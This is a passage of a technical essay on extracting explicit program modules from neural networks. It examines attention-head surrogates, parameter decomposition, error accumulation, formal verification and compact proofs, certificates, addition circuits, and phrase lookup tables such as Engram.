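Even a program with a perfect score would describe only half of an attention head, because it replaces only A, the shares of attention. It does not change the matrices that determine what the head copies, or the stream they read from. A program might show that a head attends to the previous noun, but it would be the same program whether the head copied the noun's meaning, its grammatical number or its position in the sentence.

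The hybrid is therefore not an explicit module, because only part of its input is readable text and the rest is a vector of activations that nobody has described. Leaving the copying step to the network also makes the replacement test easier to pass, since the network still supplies all the copied information. Oskin's rules for the copying heads in Mistral-7B split the work with the network in a similar way, and even with that help they recovered little more than half of what the heads contributed.

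#### One program for many heads

The program that fitted a head best was usually one written for a different head. This was true of 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama. Choosing from the whole library instead of using each head's own program raised mean similarity from 46 to 61 percent in GPT-2, and from 28 to 67 percent in TinyLlama. (The researchers did not make this comparison for Llama-3B.)

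Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to describe several heads. If so, a small library could replace many parts of a network, as advocates of extraction hope. But many of the original programs were apparently poor descriptions of their heads, which would also explain why a few generic ones beat them. If a program had no special connection to the head it was written for, we would expect about one of TinyLlama's 704 heads to be described best by its own program, and that is roughly what happened. In GPT-2, about six of the 144 heads were described best by their own programs, compared with the one expected by chance.

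Even if the programs were good, this would be evidence of duplication more than of reuse. Two heads that both attend to the previous token may copy different things, and each may serve only one task. An engineer could give both the same attention code but would still need two sets of matrices.

### Splitting the weights before naming the parts

Hayes and colleagues assume that a head is the right unit to describe. If a function is spread over several heads, each head's program could look messy even though the whole function is simple. Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts before naming them, without assuming that they match heads or neurons.

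The version that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, v, is present in the incoming vector and writes that amount of another pattern, u, to the output. There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method looks for one that meets three conditions:

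- Faithfulness, which here means that the pieces add up to the original weights.
- Minimality, which means that the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity, which means that each piece uses as little machinery as possible. A piece that belongs to one matrix and has one input pattern and one output pattern is simple in this sense.

A small matrix shows why adding up correctly is not enough. Both of these splits are exact:

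```
[2 1]   [2 0]   [0 1]
[1 2] = [1 0] + [0 2]

[2 1]   [1.5 1.5]   [ 0.5 -0.5]
[1 2] = [1.5 1.5] + [-0.5  0.5]
```

If the network's inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the upper split needs only one piece at a time, because the other returns zero, while the lower split always needs both. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the lower split is better. The split that minimality favors therefore depends on the inputs the network actually receives, and can't be determined from the weights alone.

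To decide whether the network needs a piece for a given input, the researchers check what happens when they remove it. The output must stay the same when they remove any combination of the apparently unneeded pieces, fully or in part. Removing all of those pieces together would be too weak a test. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though the network uses them. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples them at random during training.

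The 2025 paper tested the method only on toy networks whose correct parts the researchers already knew. Later work applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it for the first time to a full language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The paper also made the test of importance harder by searching for the combination of removals that does the most damage. The new version split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

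Many of the pieces responded to recognisable kinds of text. The pieces in the attention layers, including those for looking back at the previous token, typically spanned several heads. If these pieces are the true parts, a program for a single head describes a mix of fragments from several functions.

The split reproduced the model closely when all the pieces were present, but less well when the researchers relied on its claims about which ones mattered:

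| What the model runs with | Prediction error | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same prediction error. A model improves quickly at first and slowly later, so an increase of 0.01 in the error is equivalent to losing nearly a fifth of the training. With only the supposedly important pieces kept, the model has the same error as the original had after 12 percent of its training.

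The decomposition also met the condition on removing any combination only loosely. Removing the harmful combination found after 20 search steps did moderate damage, and removing the one found after 160 steps destroyed the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, but it is unclear how much robustness is enough.

A piece is also only two lists of numbers, and someone still has to work out what they mean and how the pieces interact before writing a program. The method could offer a better way to decide where a module should begin and end, though this four-layer model is far smaller than the ones people use.

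### How small errors add up

In nearly all these tests, the program differs somewhat from the network. A small difference may be harmless when one program replaces part of the network but serious after dozens of replacements, because each program works on inputs that earlier ones have already changed.

Suppose that every layer of a model contains a surrogate, and that each one adds an error of at most ε to the stream, measured as a fraction of the stream's size. Suppose also that each layer multiplies any error already in the stream by at most g. If dₙ is the error after n layers, then

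dₙ₊₁ ≤ g · dₙ + ε

Starting from zero, the error after n layers is at most

ε · (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

or n · ε if g is exactly 1. Llama-3B has 28 layers. If ε is 1 percent, the limits are:

| Effect of each layer on earlier errors | g | Largest possible error after 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10% | 0.90 | 9.5% |
| Leaves them the same size | 1.00 | 28% |
| Enlarges them by 5% | 1.05 | 58% |
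| Enlarges them by 10% | 1.10 | 134% |

The same surrogate can be good enough in one model and useless in another, because the effect of its errors depends on the rest of the network. Testing the surrogate on its own can't measure that effect.

These worst cases assume that all the errors push in the same direction. If g is 1 and the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total is closer to √28 × 1 percent, or about 5 percent. But surrogates of the same kind might make similar mistakes. If every program ignores the meaning of words, for example, the errors could all appear on the same difficult sentences.

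For programs that give a definite answer, we can count agreements instead. If each of 28 programs in a chain is right 99 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent and any mistake spoils the result, the chain is right about 75 percent of the time (0.99²⁸). At 90 percent each, the level Huang and colleagues accept for a complete program, the chain is right about 5 percent of the time. A network may do better because later layers can correct some mistakes or be unaffected by them, whereas ordinary code usually passes them on.

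The head-replacement experiments run many surrogates together, so they give a rough idea of the total error in a real model. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16 percent, which is an increase of about 0.15 in the prediction error. If this increase is proportional to the number of heads replaced, replacing all of them would add about 0.59 to the prediction error and raise perplexity by 81 percent. The real figure would almost certainly be higher, because the researchers began with the heads that were easiest to replace.

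Retraining the rest of the network can repair some of this damage, and Yan and colleagues needed some retraining for their sparse version of GPT-2 Small. This may be enough for an engineer who only wants a working system. But retraining adjusts the other layers to compensate for the surrogate's mistakes, so good performance afterwards no longer shows that the program does what the original circuit did.

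## Whether explicit modules are easier to verify

A program can be easy to verify even if it is a poor copy of the circuit it replaces, because a proof about the program doesn't depend on the circuit. When someone claims to have verified a module, they could be answering any of three questions:

1. Does the module meet its specification?
2. Does the module do what the original circuit did?
3. Does the whole system behave properly with the module in it?

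Advocates of extraction mostly take verification to mean checking that a module matches its specification. To judge how much extracting a module helps, we need to know how hard it is to prove anything about a network with no extracted modules.

### Checking a network as a whole

A property of a network f usually takes the form

if x is in D_in, then f(x) is in D_out

where D_in is the set of inputs that the property covers and D_out is the set of acceptable outputs. For example, D_in might contain every picture that differs from a certain photograph of a cat by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and D_out every output that ranks "cat" highest. A proof has to cover all of these pictures.

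Many of the networks in this research use a simple nonlinear function called ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU neuron is off when z is negative and passes z on when it is positive. If we knew which neurons were on, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, and its largest and smallest values would be easy to find. But a neuron may be on for some inputs in D_in and off for others. Take the two-neuron network

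f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and suppose we want to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 2. A quick method is to bound each neuron separately. ReLU(x) is at most 2 and ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0, so f(x) is at most 2. This is true but too weak, because no single x gives both of those values. Splitting the problem into cases solves it:

- If x is at most 1, the neuron for x − 1 is off, so f(x) = ReLU(x), which is at most 1.
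- If x is greater than 1, both neurons are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so no known method is fast in every case. The best tools combine quick bounds with splitting into cases. They can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, but going beyond a few million is still a challenge.

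The problems in the annual competition for these tools give an idea of what researchers consider worth attempting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The flight stays stable |
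| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to that of a simple linear model |
| Predictor for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | The predicted settings roughly respect physical limits |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to some or all pixels don't change the label |

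The organisers set these problems, which does not mean that the tools solved them. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, which makes the network's size less of an obstacle. The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, but they had only two or three layers. The researchers who proposed them also replaced layer normalisation, the step that caused trouble for Huang and colleagues when they decompiled transformers. Llama 3 8B has about 100,000 times as many weights as either of these transformers.

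Language models are hard to verify both because they are large and because most of what people want from them can't be specified exactly. Each property in the table is a relation between numbers that someone could write down, but nobody can list the outputs that count as a helpful answer. A module with a narrow job can avoid both problems, because it is small and its job may have an exact specification.

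Most verification tools also treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round those numbers. Manino and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function called SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which mathematically never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, its output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to 15.000003. They say that rounding differences in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs these tools produce.

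### Trying every input

If people can run a network on every possible input, as they can for addition modulo 113, they can verify it without a clever proof or an explicit module. Manino and colleagues used the same approach to establish the correct verdicts for some of their test problems. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer can test quickly.

The approach also suits small networks that make decisions. Suppose a network steers a robot on a 20-by-20 grid, and its only inputs are the robot's square and which of four directions it faces. Those inputs have 1,600 possible combinations, so we can replace the network with a table of 1,600 decisions. A model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, can then prove that the robot never enters a forbidden square, even if nobody understands how the network decides.

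Ordinary addition soon becomes too large for this. There are 10ⁿ whole numbers with up to n digits, so the number of ordered pairs is 10ⁿ × 10ⁿ = 10²ⁿ. At a million sums per second, checking them all would take this long:

| Digits in each number | Pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 317 years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

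We can't halve the work by assuming that a network gives the same answer for a + b and b + a, because it might get one right and the other wrong.

Extraction therefore adds little certainty about networks with few possible inputs. It adds more when there are too many inputs to list but the task is easy to specify, as with adding two ten-digit numbers.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the circuit

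People can also keep the network and use their understanding of its circuits to shorten a proof about it. In the main demonstration, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLPs. The researchers could check all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 17 million, so they had a true accuracy to compare with their proofs. The average was 99.92 percent.

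The models work by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. Given 5, 9, 10, 3, the attention head gives 10 about 77 percent of its attention and 9 about 22 percent, so the model outputs 10. Three 9s and a single 10 are harder, because 10 gets only 53 percent and the 9s share the rest.

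Gross and colleagues used this explanation to avoid checking most of the sequences. The head's output is a weighted average, and they proved that if a model of this kind is right on certain simpler sequences, it is also right on the sequences that mix their numbers. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 5, 9, 10, 3, for instance, they checked sequences such as 5, 5, 10, 3 and 9, 9, 10, 3. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

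They wrote 102 proof strategies, of which 100 are variants of a still shorter kind that never loops over three numbers at once. Each strategy produces a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Never loop over three numbers at once | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

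Checking only the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than checking everything and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. All three guarantees are true, but the shorter proofs give weaker ones because they assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

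Much of the skill in proving a worst-case guarantee lies in ruling out combinations of values that can't occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, 10y and z − 10y, where y and z can each be 0 or 1. The smallest value of 10y is 0 and the smallest value of z − 10y is −10, so bounding them separately gives a minimum of −10. But the first value needs y = 0 and the second needs y = 1. If we know that the second part depends mostly on y, we can move its average over z, 0.5 − 10y, into the first part. The parts become 0.5 and z − 0.5, whose minimums add up to 0, the correct answer. Without this trick, the third guarantee in the table falls from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

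In this method, a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the proof makes no favourable assumptions about the parts the explanation gets wrong. Gross and colleagues found that when a model's attention followed their simple description more closely, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used to score the explanation.

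In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs promising, partly for this reason. (Jaburi had contributed part of a proof to the earlier work.) They point to two studies of the same algorithmic task whose explanations both looked valid but contradicted each other. Turning each explanation into a proof could show which one accounts for more of the model's behaviour.

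But the method had trouble even with a single attention head. The head's attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together. Replacing their product with a simple approximation causes a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would shorten the proof, but the proof would then have to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a network. If they are right, even a good understanding of every circuit in a large model wouldn't lead to a short proof about the whole model.

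### Certificates that record tests

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) is a more recent method that has been run on full language models, although it offers a different kind of guarantee. It rewrites each layer of a model in a standard format and issues a certificate recording how closely the rewritten layer reproduces the original on certain prompts. The certificate also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the files, so that anyone can confirm they have the same version and repeat the measurements.

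A layer typically receives a certificate if its output is within 0.01 of the original for at least 94 percent of the tokens, and if tokens whose prediction error hardly changes account for at least 90 percent of the total error. One set of certificates for GPT-2 Small used two prompts. The harder set for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, used ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. The certificates are test results rather than proofs, and Andric states that they don't establish anything about text outside the test.

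The extracted layers are also no simpler or easier to read than the originals. In all the experiments, Andric copied the original weights into the new format, so the only errors came from small numerical differences between two pieces of software. When copies replaced every layer of TinyLlama, its perplexity changed by about 0.00006. This shows that the software works, but the result is unsurprising because the weights are the same.

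Andric does prove one general result, using Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It extends the calculation of accumulated errors in the previous section by giving each layer its own growth factor:

total error ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_last

Here εᵢ is the largest error that layer i adds, and each L is the largest factor by which a later layer can multiply an existing error. The theorem requires εᵢ to be a bound for every input, but the certificates measure it on a few prompts, so the conclusion doesn't follow for other text.

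The growth factors cause a further problem. Andric calculated upper limits on these factors for five TinyLlama layers, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000. If each of the 21 layers after the first multiplied errors by 100,000, an error of 0.002 in the first layer could grow to about 2 × 10¹⁰². The largest error Andric observed was about 2. The real growth is far smaller than the limits allow, but we can't use that fact in a proof until someone explains why it's true.

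Certificates like these would still be useful for keeping track of modules. If an engineer changed a module, its hash would no longer match, and anyone who checked it would know that the old test results no longer applied.

### An addition network inside a larger one

Most proposals for modules assume that a component remains reliable when it becomes part of a larger system. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) tested this with a network that adds. The latest version of the paper covers 46 small transformers trained to add, subtract or do both with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Of these, 29 made fewer than 10 mistakes each on a million test questions.

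That is excellent accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the model is always right. Even if a model gets a million random questions right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, it would get 300 trillion ten-digit sums wrong. The hardest sums are also rare. In 555 + 448, a carry from the units passes through every column and changes the first digit of the answer. The longest carry chains occur in only about 3 of every 10,000 random ten-digit questions, so the researchers added more of them to the training data.

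The models write the answer from left to right, so they need to know about the carry before they write anything. Quirke and colleagues describe an exact method that gives each column one of three labels:

- 1 if the two digits add up to 10 or more, so the column certainly produces a carry;
- 0 if they add up to 8 or less, so it certainly doesn't;
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9, because the result then depends on the column to the right. (The units column has nothing to its right, so a sum of 9 there gets the label 0.)

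For 555 + 448, the labels from left to right are U, U and 1. To find out whether the hundreds column produces a carry, the method moves right until it reaches a label other than U. That label is 1, so the hundreds column produces a carry and the answer is 1003. For 555 + 444, the labels are U, U and 0, so there is no carry and the answer is 999.

Quirke and colleagues found the parts needed for this method in all 27 accurate models that could add, and confirmed the details with interventions on four of those models. When they kept only the identified parts of a five-digit model and replaced the rest with averages, the model retained 94 percent of its accuracy. It retained none when they instead kept a random selection of parts of the same size.

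They then copied the weights of an accurate addition model into a larger network and trained it on 80 percent subtraction and 20 percent addition. Most of these networks became accurate at both tasks quite quickly. In one example, 48 of the 96 parts the network used came from the addition model. The network used 42 of those 48 for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for subtractions with a negative answer.

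The copied parts changed, however. A part that had computed only the last digit of a + b typically learned to compute the last digits of a − b and b − a as well. The three kinds of question share this part, but this is not reuse in the strict sense, because the part does a different calculation for each. The final-layer MLPs that combine a digit with a carry or borrow are a better candidate for strict reuse, since they serve all three kinds of question.

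This training changed the larger network's weights, so none of the earlier test results applied and the researchers had to test it again from the beginning. The networks for 5 to 8 digits passed, but those for longer numbers were less accurate. A specification written for the original part, "return the last digit of a + b", would also have been incomplete.

The obvious remedy is to keep the verified part fixed. Quirke and colleagues tried something close to this by restoring the copied weights every 100 training steps. Accuracy fell, even though the larger network had an extra layer and an extra attention head in each layer that could still learn. This suggests that a network may learn a new task partly by changing components that someone has already checked. Fixed modules might still work with a better connection between the old and new parts.

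Verifying a circuit also requires finding all of its parts, and the way researchers identify them can miss some, as it did in the larger networks. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the parts they had identified in a six-digit network, it retained about 50 percent of its accuracy on positive subtractions and 37 percent on negative ones. The missing parts were attention heads that carried the borrow. The search had overlooked their role because several heads did this job together, so removing any one of them had little effect. Restoring about ten parts brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94 percent.

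### Proving that code is correct

The usual schoolbook method for addition is a short program. With the digits listed from the units upwards, it is

```
carry = 0
for i in 0 to n - 1:
    s = a[i] + b[i] + carry
    out[i] = s % 10
    carry = s // 10
out[n] = carry
```

where `//` divides and rounds down. Its specification is that the number written in `out` equals the sum of the numbers written in `a` and `b`. A proof follows the loop one step at a time. Let Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Rᵢ be the values of the lowest i digits of `a`, `b` and `out`, and let cᵢ be the carry after i steps. The claim is that, after every step,

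Rᵢ + cᵢ · 10ⁱ = Aᵢ + Bᵢ

At the start all these values are zero, so the claim holds. In each step, the program splits s = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ into a digit and a new carry, and s = outᵢ + 10 · cᵢ₊₁. Therefore

Rᵢ₊₁ + cᵢ₊₁ · 10ⁱ⁺¹ = Rᵢ + s · 10ⁱ = Aᵢ + Bᵢ + (aᵢ + bᵢ) · 10ⁱ = Aᵢ₊₁ + Bᵢ₊₁

and the claim still holds. After the last step, the program writes the final carry as the top digit, which gives the right sum. These few lines cover numbers of any length, including the ten-digit pairs that would take 3.2 million years to check.

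The proof is short because the same step repeats and one equation describes it. Writing something as code doesn't guarantee a short proof. Manino and colleagues wrote neural networks and their components as ordinary C programs and gave them to eight leading software verification tools. On 912 problems with known answers, the tools were right 11 percent of the time on average and wrong 3 percent of the time. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. A network written in C still has the same cases to split. For the same reason, it would be hard to prove anything about the 16-million-line program that Huang and colleagues got from a small transformer before they simplified it.

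An exact module also can't always match the circuit it replaces. Suppose an addition network gets one sum in a million wrong. No program can both add correctly and match that network exactly. People would prefer the correct program for a calculator, but curve detection has no specification, so if a module and the circuit disagreed, nothing could settle which was mistaken.

#### Having a language model write the proof

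Formal verification has been rare because it takes much more work than writing the program, but language models may change that. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked them to write both the code and a proof that it met the specification, a task they call vericoding. A separate program checked each proof, and on most tasks the model had five attempts and received any error messages.

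The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus are programming systems that leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs the steps written out. The task sets were not identical, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Success at the easier job of proving existing Dafny code correct rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. These results are for 2025 models, and current models may well do better.

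If this continues, the cost of writing proofs will stop being a good reason not to use verified modules. The specification will matter more. One of the tasks is binary addition, where lists of 0s and 1s represent numbers with the lowest digit first. The specification has two requirements:

- The output contains only 0s and 1s.
- The value of the output equals the sum of the values of the inputs.

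A specification that constrains only the value of an adder's output rules out wrong sums but allows outputs of different lengths. In binary with the lowest digit first, [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] both have the value 4, so a program can add any number of zeros to the end of the list and still meet the specification. If the next component expects exactly three digits, it could fail even though the adder has a valid proof.

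Some specifications are so weak that a useless program can meet them. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is very short. Bursuc and colleagues looked for such problems when they translated tasks between languages, using a language model to check the translations. They then inspected a random sample by hand and still found a few specifications that allowed trivial solutions. Some had been translated incorrectly, while others were incomplete because the people who wrote them had left out part of what they meant.

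A proof checker can't detect a mistake in the specification, because the proof that the program meets it can still be valid. Someone has to compare the specification with what they want the program to do. It helps to try the specification on deliberately bad programs, such as one that returns an empty list, and see whether it rejects them.

### From a correct module to a correct system

Suppose an engineer puts the proven adder into a language model. The proof typically guarantees that the adder returns the sum of any two valid numbers it receives, but not that those are the numbers in the user's question. The rest of the network still has to recognise that the question calls for addition, find the two numbers, convert them into digits and use the result. If it passes on the right numbers 99 percent of the time and then uses the result correctly 98 percent of the time, the system is right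 about 97 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.98), even though the adder's sums are always correct.

To extend the proof to the whole system, the engineer would have to prove that the network always passes the right numbers to the module. That proof would have to cover every way of asking for a sum in ordinary language, such as "What do 226 apples and 68 apples make?", so the engineer would again face the difficulties of verifying a large network without a clear specification. This may still be easier than verifying a network that does the addition itself, since copying a number is simpler than adding.

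An explicit module's inputs are also readable, so an engineer can record and check them without a proof. If the question contains 226 and the adder receives 262, a simple check can catch the mistake and show that it occurred before the adder. In an ordinary circuit, the same mistake would be part of a vector of several thousand numbers, mixed with all the other information the network represents there.

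## Whether explicit modules are easier to cache and faster to run

Because a module's inputs are readable, an engineer can tell when an input recurs and reuse the stored result. The stored result is reliable only if the function depends only on its stated inputs. If the output also depends on an earlier sentence, for example, the answer stored for one text may be wrong in another. Storing answers also takes time, so inputs have to recur often enough for reuse to save more time than storage takes.

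### When storing a result pays

Suppose that a lookup costs L and that computing the function costs C. Let m be the miss rate, the share of calls for which the program has no stored answer. Each call then costs, on average,

L + m · C

Without a cache, each call would cost C. The cache therefore saves time only if the share of calls it can answer, 1 − m, is greater than L/C. Here are three invented cases, with costs in microseconds:

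| Function | Lookup | Computation | Miss rate | Average with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, with inputs that often recur | 2 | 100 | 10% | 12 |
| Slow, with inputs that rarely recur | 2 | 100 | 99% | 101 |
| Fast, with inputs that always recur | 2 | 1 | 0% | 2 |

The cache makes the first function about eight times faster and the second slightly slower. The third takes twice as long as before, even though every lookup succeeds. A one-line program such as `(a + b) % p` is like the third function. Extraction can therefore reduce the benefit of caching to some extent, because a program that needs much less compute than the circuit it replaces may already run too fast for a cache to save time.

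Most circuits inside a network are hard to cache because their inputs are activations, which depend on the earlier text and so rarely repeat exactly. A program could round these vectors so that similar ones share a stored answer, but coarse rounding makes the answers less accurate, and finer rounding greatly increases the number of possible inputs. Halving the size of the rounding steps doubles the number of possible values in each dimension, which means 4 times as many possible inputs for a vector of 2 numbers and about 10³⁰ times as many for a vector of 100. Real activations fill only a small part of this space, which makes the problem milder.

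Transformers already use a key-value cache, which does a different job. When a model writes a text one token at a time, each attention head needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. These don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. Another text can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same tokens.

The key-value cache also takes up memory and takes time to read. In each of its 32 layers, Llama 3 8B stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each a list of 128 two-byte numbers, for a total of 131,072 bytes per token. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DuoAttention* that the cache for a text of about a million tokens takes 137 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte graphics chip can hold. The model also has to read the stored keys and values again for every new token it writes.

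### A table of phrases inside a language model

A cache inside a network would work better if its inputs were words instead of activations. Fixed phrases are good candidates for caching because they recur and usually mean the same thing. In one experiment, a language model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented the last word as a country in its first layers and as a royal title a few layers later. It didn't identify the person until around the sixth layer. The model repeats this work every time the phrase appears.

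Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, give the model a table for such phrases. Their module, Engram, comes from DeepSeek and Peking University and works as follows:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple". This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens as one sequence and the last three as another.
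3. It applies eight hash functions to each sequence. A hash function is a fixed calculation that scatters its inputs over a range of numbers, and here each result is a row number in a table.
4. It joins the 16 rows into one vector, e.
5. It compares e with the stream h at that position and computes a gate, α, between 0 and 1.
6. It multiplies a transformed version of e by α and adds the result to the stream. (A small extra step also mixes in neighbouring positions.)

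There are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three tokens, far too many for each to have its own row, so different phrases share rows. Two phrases are very unlikely to share all eight rows, so the combination of rows is usually enough to distinguish them.

The gate is

α = σ(k · h / √d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here k is another transformed version of e, d is the length of the vectors, and the module rescales both k and h first. (The e inside σ is the usual mathematical constant.) The gate lets through 95 percent of the stored information if the match score in the brackets is 3, and 5 percent if it is −3. The gate helps when a phrase has several meanings or when its rows are mostly used for other phrases.

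Only the first four steps meet the conditions for caching, because the gate depends on the rest of the text. The model learned Engram's rows during training, along with its other weights, so Engram is not a cache in the strict sense, which would store results computed by a slower function.

#### What the table improves

The main comparison is unusually fair because both models have 26.7 billion weights, use 3.8 billion of them for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One is an ordinary mixture of experts with 72 experts for the router to choose from. The other has 55 experts, and the 5.7 billion weights this frees go into the table.

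| Test | Ordinary | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The two tests of factual recall improved least, even though one might expect a table of phrases to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues think that with the table, the early layers no longer need to recognise phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. They found that the activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the ordinary one. This fits their explanation, although similar activations don't prove that the layers do the same work.

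The model relies on the table for facts. With the table switched off, it kept only 29 percent of its score on TriviaQA, but 93 percent of its score on a reading comprehension test. These figures may overstate the table's role, because the model was never trained to work without it.

The researchers also varied the table's share of the weights that a given token doesn't use, with the rest going to experts. The model performed best when the table held 20 to 25 percent of these weights. At about 60 percent, it no longer outperformed the ordinary model. Stored phrases can replace some of a language model's computation, but not the part that depends on context.

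Engram made the models slightly slower. Adding a table of 100 billion weights to a model with 4 billion cut its output by 1.9 percent, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second. A model with 8 billion weights slowed by 2.8 percent. The loss is small because the table's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the graphics chip is still working on the first layer. It can't fetch experts that early, because the router needs the activations before it can choose them.

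Engram could still save time indirectly if it let a smaller model match the quality of a larger one. The 4-billion-parameter model with the table ran 40 percent faster than the 8-billion-parameter model without one. The test measured only speed, so it doesn't show whether the smaller model was as good.

### Tables that borrow from trained models

*Memory Grafting*, by Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), comes closer to a real cache. The researchers took the million most common sequences of each length from two to four tokens, ran another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on each sequence by itself, and stored the activations at the last token. They attached this table to a much smaller model at the start of its training. At each position, the small model looks up the longest stored sequence that matches the recent text, or uses an ordinary Engram table if none matches.

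Running each phrase by itself makes its activations cacheable because, with no earlier text to influence them, they depend only on the phrase. But the stored vector can't reflect the context, so the small model again needs a gate.

Building a table of three million entries took about 3 hours on one A100 chip. In models with 2.8 billion trainable weights, the average score on nine tests was 51.95 for an ordinary mixture of experts, 52.43 with Engram and 53.86 with Memory Grafting. In models with 0.92 billion, the averages were 45.62, 45.03 and 46.98, in the same order. Engram alone made the smaller model slightly worse, perhaps because too many phrases shared rows in its small table.

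The models had the same number of trainable weights, but the comparison was still unequal because the borrowed tables added about 12 billion fixed numbers from a larger model that was itself expensive to train. The usual way to transfer knowledge from a large model is to train the small one to imitate it, but the researchers left out that comparison because of its cost. The model with Memory Grafting ran at 95 percent of the ordinary model's speed and trained at 92 percent.

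As the table grew, the share of positions with a match rose more and more slowly, which is what we should expect from language. Suppose there are a billion different sequences, and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank. The most common million would then account for 68 percent of all occurrences, and the most common ten million for 78 percent, so ten times as much memory would remove only about a third of the remaining misses.

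*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses no stored table. Its module averages the model's existing vectors for the last two tokens, and separately for the last three. It compares each average with the stream and adds those that point in a similar direction. The module needs no training, and it raised six models' average scores across ten tests by 0.98 to 1.72 points.

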